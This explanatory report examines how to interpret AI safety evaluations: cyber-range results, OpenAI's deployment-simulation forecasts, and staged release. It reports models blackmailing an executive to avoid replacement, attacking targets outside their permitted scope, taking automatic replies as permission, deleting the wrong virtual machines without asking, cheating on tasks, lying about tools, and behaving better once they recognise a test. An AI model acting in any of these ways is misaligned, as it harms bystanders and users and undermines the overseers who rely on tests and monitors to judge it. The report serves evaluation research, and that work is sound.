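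$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.3$ and $n=10$, the interval is about 11% to 60%. The model might finish one attempt in nine or more than half of them.

Small numbers of attempts make it hard to compare models. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The 95% confidence interval for the newer version's success rate, 31% to 83%, overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

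AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also varied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 successes in 10, and AISI later gave 3 in 10. That difference means little, and so does any ranking that depends on it.

Three successes are enough to show that the model can finish this network. Estimating how often it succeeds takes more runs, and how many depends on the precision required. AISI would need more than 300 attempts to narrow the range from 11%–60% to about five points either side of 30%.

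### A harder network and a setup error

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to control of the network. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

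Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. However, an error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, but without passwords. The runs therefore show that the models could take over the network from inside, not that they could have broken in from outside, which was part of the original test.

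Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences between the test network and a real company's. The test network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. Automated protection was running, but no security staff responded to it. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in virtual machines. That may matter, since the goal was to obtain an administrator's credential.

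Not all of these differences make the task easier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that many working networks may be less secure than the simulated one. It also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Unrequested attacks in the September 2026 simulation

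In the network tests, AISI told the models to attack, but its September 2026 simulation tested whether they would attack a target without permission. In the most serious runs, the model tried to solve its puzzle with a supply-chain attack, in which harmful code is hidden in software maintained by outsiders. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and with its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking activity) turned off, so the results concern the model's own behaviour and not the protected product.

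According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs reached this last stage, compared with 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account under a false identity, so a larger budget might have produced more attacks.

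If Astra's 500 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around its 29.2% rate would be about 25% to 33%. The five runs of each scenario probably resemble each other, which would make the real interval wider. If half the variation in outcomes lies between scenarios, the 500 runs provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval becomes roughly 23% to 37%. Both intervals apply only to scenarios like AISI's, which the researchers designed to elicit this behaviour.

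In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs. The instructions in those runs listed the permitted parts of the network but did not say outright that everything else was forbidden. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying this, Astra reached the last stage in only 4 of 49 runs. Even so, a bank would be unlikely to accept an agent that broke the rule in 8% of such cases.

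In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, and it treated the automatic reply as permission in 44%. Such a reply is realistic for an agent running overnight without supervision, but it means the rate partly reflects the absence of a person who could have said no.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the results AISI published in November for eight models in the same kind of simulation. The Mythos and Opus models come from Anthropic and the others from OpenAI.

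| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Usual reason given for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
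| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column affect how to interpret the zeros. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier or the model were more capable. Opus 5.5 usually called the attack harmful or outside the rules. Many runs contained both kinds of reason. They come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the behaviour.

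AISI also used a simulation to investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer during a test in July. The researchers took a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with emulated tools. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also explicitly ordered it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

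When the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it directly, it mostly answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. A questionnaire would therefore have missed the problem. This is a good reason to observe agents in a sandbox, even though building one takes much more work than writing questions.

### An invented workplace

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), models controlled an email account at a fictional company. Each model had a goal, such as promoting American industry. From the messages it learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It could do nothing, argue its case, or use the affair to blackmail him.

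The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In variants of the story, some models used blackmail when there was only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. With neither, blackmail almost disappeared. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the 96% rate because they identify conditions that affected the models' behaviour.

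Critics objected that the scenario made blackmail the obvious response. An employee would rarely learn of their own dismissal and their boss's affair from the same few emails. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that putting the important facts so close together might have made blackmail unusually prominent, and that the model might have treated every detail as something it had to use. They also knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

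Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticised research into AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. The blackmail study's repeated runs and control conditions partly address this criticism. But 100 runs of one story give a precise estimate only for that story. Researchers would learn more about workplaces in general by running 100 different stories once each, if they had a sensible way to choose the stories.

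Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, gave models another way to object in a version of the scenario. Across ten models, the average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1% when the company offered an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This supports the critics' view that the original situation was too restrictive. It also gives companies a reason to provide such a channel, since some real agents may have similarly few options.

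### Impossible tasks and cheating

A test can also push a model towards rule-breaking by giving it a job it can't do honestly. According to the summary in one of AISI's published starting states, the only promising route requires a key the model cannot obtain. A model that accepts this must give up or try something outside the rules. The result shows how the model behaves when it is stuck, but estimating its behaviour in ordinary work also requires knowing how often agents get stuck.

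Some researchers deliberately make tasks impossible so that cheating is easy to count. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the instructions for a programming task contradict the tests that the program must pass, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions.

Cheating can make capability tests harder to interpret, as METR (2026) found when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. For example, Sol found hidden code that described the expected answer to one task. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

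Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks. It solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the tester discards those attempts, it is 8 out of 14, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. METR's three readings for Sol were much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
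| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. How the cheating attempts were treated mattered so much because discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

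None of the three rules measures what a model can do without cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting cheating as success credits the model for exploiting weaknesses in the test that a real job may not have. METR did not consider any of its numbers robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

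Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would help more than choosing a better scoring rule. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat. The problem extends beyond one model or organisation, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Models that recognise the test

A sandbox test can overstate or understate risk, depending on what the model infers about the sandbox. If it infers that its surroundings are probably simulated, an attack will seem harmless, and the test may exaggerate how often the model would attack real people. A model may also infer that it is probably being tested for good behaviour and behave better than it otherwise would, so that the test understates the risk.

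In AISI's November results, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It was right, since language models were writing the replies, but its reasons were not always good. It once called a code suspicious for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the code had 64.

Astra's attack rate is therefore hard to compare with Sol's. Souly and colleagues think that recognising the simulation may have driven some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and it was breaking its instructions whether or not the targets were real. A model's belief that its target is simulated also gives little reassurance because it can be wrong, as it was in July when Mythos 5 called a real person simulated.

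The second observation concerns the newer Anthropic models in the table. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

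A simple calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $r_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The tester observes

$$r=a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose two versions of a model misbehave 20% of the time when they think the work is real and never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new one recognises 95%, the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests falls from 18% to 1%, even though both versions would behave the same way with customers if they believed the work was real.

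Testers cannot rule out the effect of test recognition by looking only at the runs in which the model shows no sign of it. In the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a model already inclined to blackmail may be less likely to question the situation. A model can also recognise a test without writing this down.

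Changing a model's internal state comes closer to an experiment on whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic found that the model almost never resorted to blackmail in such scenarios. When its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases. This is evidence that recognition had improved the results somewhat, though such interventions can also disturb a model in other ways.

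More realistic environments also help, and replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, is one way to leave fewer clues. But connecting the model to real services to make a test more realistic can be dangerous.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

How often an agent will fail in use depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on what the model does in it. If situation $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the agent's tasks, and the agent fails in it at rate $r_i$, then the overall rate is

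$$P=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

AISI's simulation estimates $r$ for one kind of situation, a long and difficult hacking task with internet access and no supervisor. If one task in 100 were like this and the 29.2% rate held in deployment, these tasks would add 292 attacks per 100,000 tasks. If one in 10,000 were, they would add about 3. The simulation doesn't measure how common such tasks are. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably block many of the attacks.

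OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In another of its tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks.

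OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be right, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in its new model looking safer. Astra might respect limits better in most work but worse when it has failed for 19 hours at a puzzle it treats as simulated. The better model for a company would then depend on the work it has for them. A bank whose agent replaces lost cards should give more weight to tests with accounts and callers than to either set of hacking results, and it needs records of real calls to find out how often each kind of call occurs.

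## Pre-release estimates compared with live use

Before a bank releases a new version of its agent, it can replay recorded customer calls that the old version handled and see how the new one responds. After release, it can check whether the new version behaves the same way with customers. Williams and colleagues used this method, which they call Deployment Simulation, for ChatGPT and published their forecasts alongside the live results.

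### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with Y and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. They call the remaining text the prefix. X then writes the next reply in a setting as close to the real product as they can make it.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and write fixed instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind. The forecast for each kind is the rate at which the grader flags it. For example, if the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for inventing search results, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Once people are using X, the same grader applies the same instructions to X's live conversations.

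X writes only one reply per conversation. Suppose an impostor hung up after the bank's old agent refused his first request. The new agent might have kept him talking and given in three messages later, but the record has no second message from him for it to answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is more reassuring for ordinary chat than for a bank worried about patient fraudsters.

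The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so its results cover only part of one product's traffic.

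The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content OpenAI doesn't allow or responses to vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others are ways of misleading the user. For example, "fabricated facts" means the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

### Three versions of the GPT-5.4 test

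Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the new forecasts couldn't have been adjusted to fit them, but these were not strictly pre-release forecasts. The tests on earlier models were retrospective.

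The team predicted that the simulation would give better estimates than two other methods. The first was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

| Forecasts | Closer than the last model's rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
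|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from a test that keeps the size of the gap between the two methods in each category but randomly flips which method did better. A p-value of 0.66 means that about two thirds of these random arrangements favor the simulation at least as much as the real result does. The simulation never showed a convincing advantage over the last model's rate, and the only forecasts the team made before release didn't show one over Challenging Prompts either.

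The last row corrects two mistakes that the researchers found after seeing the outcomes. Both mistakes favoured their own method. One was a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because of the timing, they say the final result against Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Publishing all three rows makes the study more credible than publishing only the final row would.

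### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation appears most accurate at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Pooling three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in the categories that Challenging Prompts covers where the live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). In one typical success, the simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the live rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

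The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism. Challenging Prompts had recorded no extremist replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. That scoring is fair, since the test couldn't register a change, but these three cases account for most of the gap between the methods. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

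The simulation was right on 8 of the 14 smaller changes, and Challenging Prompts was right on 9. Neither is much better than guessing, though these changes matter least. Across all 20 categories, including those Challenging Prompts can't measure, the simulation got 84% of the larger changes right.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means the live rate was 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs from three releases.

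These figures need a baseline for comparison. Some behaviours are always common and others always rare, so forecasts based only on the old rates would also show a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the assumption that nothing would change both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The table shows nine of the 20 categories, including the biggest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

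| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Remarking that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
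| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of lying about tools tripled. Someone relying on the old rate would have had no warning of the increase, but the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it selects categories where the old rate was a bad forecast, and nobody can identify those before release. At that point, a developer can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. On the published figures, it differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these, but the forecast was closer than the old rate in only four of the eight,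 so a developer would have had little reason to trust a large predicted change over the old rate.

Harassment shows one cause of the trouble, and a partial remedy. The forecast of 36.5 looks like a big improvement on GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0. But when the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 itself, they got only 37.6. The simulation produced too little harassment from both models and predicted almost no difference between them. Applying the simulated change to the old live rate gives

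$$56.0\times\frac{36.5}{37.6}\approx 54$$

which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast was. The direction test above benefits from the same comparison of one simulation with another.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but not that the simulation had not beaten the old rate. The omitted result is at least as important to a developer deciding whether to pay for the method.

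### The calculator error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model passes off sums as web searches. The researchers predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was about 35.2. In the roughly 700,000 live conversations they sampled, those rates imply about 12 and 246 cases respectively. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

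The effect of this miss on the overall result depends on the scoring rule. Error factors such as "21 times" don't lend themselves well to statistical testing, so the researchers used a logarithmic score to compare the simulation with its two rivals. If a behaviour occurs $K$ times in $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$L(p)=-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Lower is better. For a rare behaviour with an observed rate of $q$, forecasting $p$ instead of $q$ adds a penalty of approximately

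$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}-q+p$$

With both rates expressed per 100,000, the simulation's penalty for calculator hacking is about 73, compared with 17 for the old rate. Its forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but that behaviour is nine times as common as calculator hacking, so the penalty is about 105, compared with 5 for the old rate. The simulation does better on lying about tools, with almost no penalty, compared with about 98 for the old rate.

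The 21-fold error doesn't explain on its own why the simulation failed to beat the old rate, because the simulation is still slightly behind if we leave out calculator hacking. If we leave out fabricated facts instead, it moves ahead. Because the overall result depends on one category in 20, the test is weak evidence for or against the simulation, and another release might easily produce a different result.

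Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at discovering new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of during the period. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also already knew the behaviour existed, whereas a real audit would have to find it without that knowledge. For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found nothing new above the study's detection threshold. Concluding that there was nothing to find assumes the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Researchers could test this assumption by planting a few invented misbehaviours and counting how many the audit catches.

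### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one or because users' conversations change. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on prefixes from its own live traffic. Write $r(X)$ for the live rate of model X, and $r(X\to Y)$ for its simulated rate on conversations taken from model Y. Then

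$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to Y)}=\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X\to Y)}$$

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the environment error, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. The second is the input error, since both rates come from the simulation and only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a forecast and the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

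The test environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used to run the model in testing and in the live product, which they say they have since fixed. A behaviour involving the browser tool would plausibly be especially sensitive to such differences.

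This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment but can't know next month's conversations in advance. However, users had no strong reason to talk to GPT-5.4 very differently from GPT-5.2. If a new version could make purchases, people would make requests that appear in no old conversation, and the input error could become much larger. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after such a change.

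In a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than they did from one model to the next. Updates to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model explain some of this weekly variation, so the comparison is imperfect. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but now think that using only the latest ones might have worked better. A bank might reasonably use November's calls for most forecasts and last December's for the holiday rush.

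### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations should leave a model with fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or not. They also looked for statements in the model's reasoning that its alignment was being tested, and measured metagaming, any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the work.

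| Measure | Live use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests ranged from coding and mathematics problems to scenarios that give a model a chance to scheme. The separate copy mostly identified them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It also misclassified some live conversations as tests, often those of people trying out the model or doing homework.

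These figures strongly support the claim that replayed chats don't look like traditional tests. They are weaker evidence that a model could never tell a replay from live use. Replayed and live conversations contain the same kinds of user messages, so a model that judges by those messages will treat them alike. The comparison also tested GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model sees earlier replies that another model wrote and might notice the difference in style.

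Models mentioned tests slightly less often in the simulation than in live use. In a forum discussion of the research by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggested that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the simulation included slightly too few of these events.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. An agent that fixes software may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files it worked on last month have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on today's live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

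Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, as AISI did in its hacking simulation, but gave the model much more information. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call as the old one. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing anything.

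To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated continuations of a session and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them. However, the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for each over eight rounds. A stronger or less familiar judge might have identified the real continuation more often. In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

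The original session is least helpful when the new agent does something the old one never did. At the bank, the simulator can return the recorded address if both agents look it up, but if only the new agent tries to send a card to a hotel, the simulator has to generate the card system's response without a recorded one to use. This is a serious limit because new actions are often the ones the bank most wants to test.

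Comparing simulated misbehaviour rates with real ones is a better check on the simulation than realism scores. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The researchers then predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers had each newer model write a reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two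 models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. If a forecast from WildChat is 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate could easily be 1 or 100. An auditor could use these forecasts to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to check a developer's claim that it has halved the rate of one.

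For the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other categories, though a few very large misses may account for much of the difference. The larger error isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. A public collection of real agent sessions would help auditors more than a larger collection of old chats.

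Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The grader needs the reasoning to detect concealed uncertainty because an answer can sound confident whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or because ordinary faults, such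 as made-up facts, dominate both scores. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence about dangerous behaviour. The grader was an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models, though a different OpenAI grader gave almost the same order.

No outside group seems to have replicated the forecasts on private data, and no other developer seems to have published similar forecasts alongside the live rates. Everything known about the method's accuracy comes from the company that invented it and sells the models.

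### The next three releases

OpenAI kept using the method, so later releases could have tested it further. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI estimated the model's rates of unwanted behavior from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi noted more overconfident answers and more pretending to be human, but fewer invented tool results, and judged that the changes roughly balanced out.

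Nobody knows how accurate those estimates were. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's live rates, and it promised to prioritize such checks. The fifth step, repeating the measurement after release, distinguishes this method from an ordinary safety test, and OpenAI missed it for the next model. It could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old simulation until the live results came in, even while building a better one.

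According to the same system card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own live conversations, which removes the input error, and the median error was still a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It made these predictions by comparing two simulations, as in the harassment example, which avoids some of the bias. But it accepted any change with a p-value below 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so on average one in ten categories with no real change would pass. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in the simulation, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, a low simulated rate for that behaviour is weak evidence that users won't encounter it.

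The forecast for coding work did better. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of its employees' sessions then showed increases of a similar size. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it picked three others without asking and wiped work from them. The forecast was a useful success on an important kind of failure, but OpenAI gave no figures for how close the predicted and observed increases were. Some of the replayed sessions also came from employees already using an early version of the same model, which made the forecast easier.

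OpenAI says the simulations have informed its mitigations and release decisions, but it doesn't describe a particular decision that one of them changed.

### When the grader misses the same thing twice

The same AI grader counts misbehaviour in the simulation and in live use, so comparing the two counts can't reveal errors the grader makes in both, however much data is collected. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects half of these lies in both settings. It counts 20 in each, so the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

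The grader relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, so its accuracy can change from one model to the next. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be better behaved, but the flag count alone can't show this, because the grader may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer its behaviour from its reasoning, is lower than Sol's. If, hypothetically, the grader caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly.

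People could check for lies the grader missed by reading replies it passed. In the example with 40 lies per 100,000, they would have to read 10,000 of those replies to find about two.

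## Supervised trials and staged release

A limited trial is worth running after a simulation because real users report failures that nobody put on a list, make requests that no tester thought of, and tell their colleagues which tricks worked. If the bank's agent sends a card to a stranger, for example, the real customer will eventually complain, even if an automated grader did not flag the conversation.

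Unlike failures in a simulation, failures in a trial can hurt people, so the organisers usually keep it small, have staff approve the riskiest steps and invite people they trust. If the bank starts with 300 of its own employees, for example, it will learn about confusing wording and slow replies but almost nothing about fraud, because employees who know the bank is watching are unlikely to impersonate each other. If staff also approve every new address, the trial measures how well the agent and the staff do together, and the agent might do much worse alone.

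### The same job in a simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has tried agents on the same job first in simulation and then in the real world. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The model had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and arrange restocking. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using real information about each company.

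The customers were only a formula. In simplified form, the daily sales of a product were

$$S=b\left(1+e\,\frac{p-p_0}{p_0}\right)m$$

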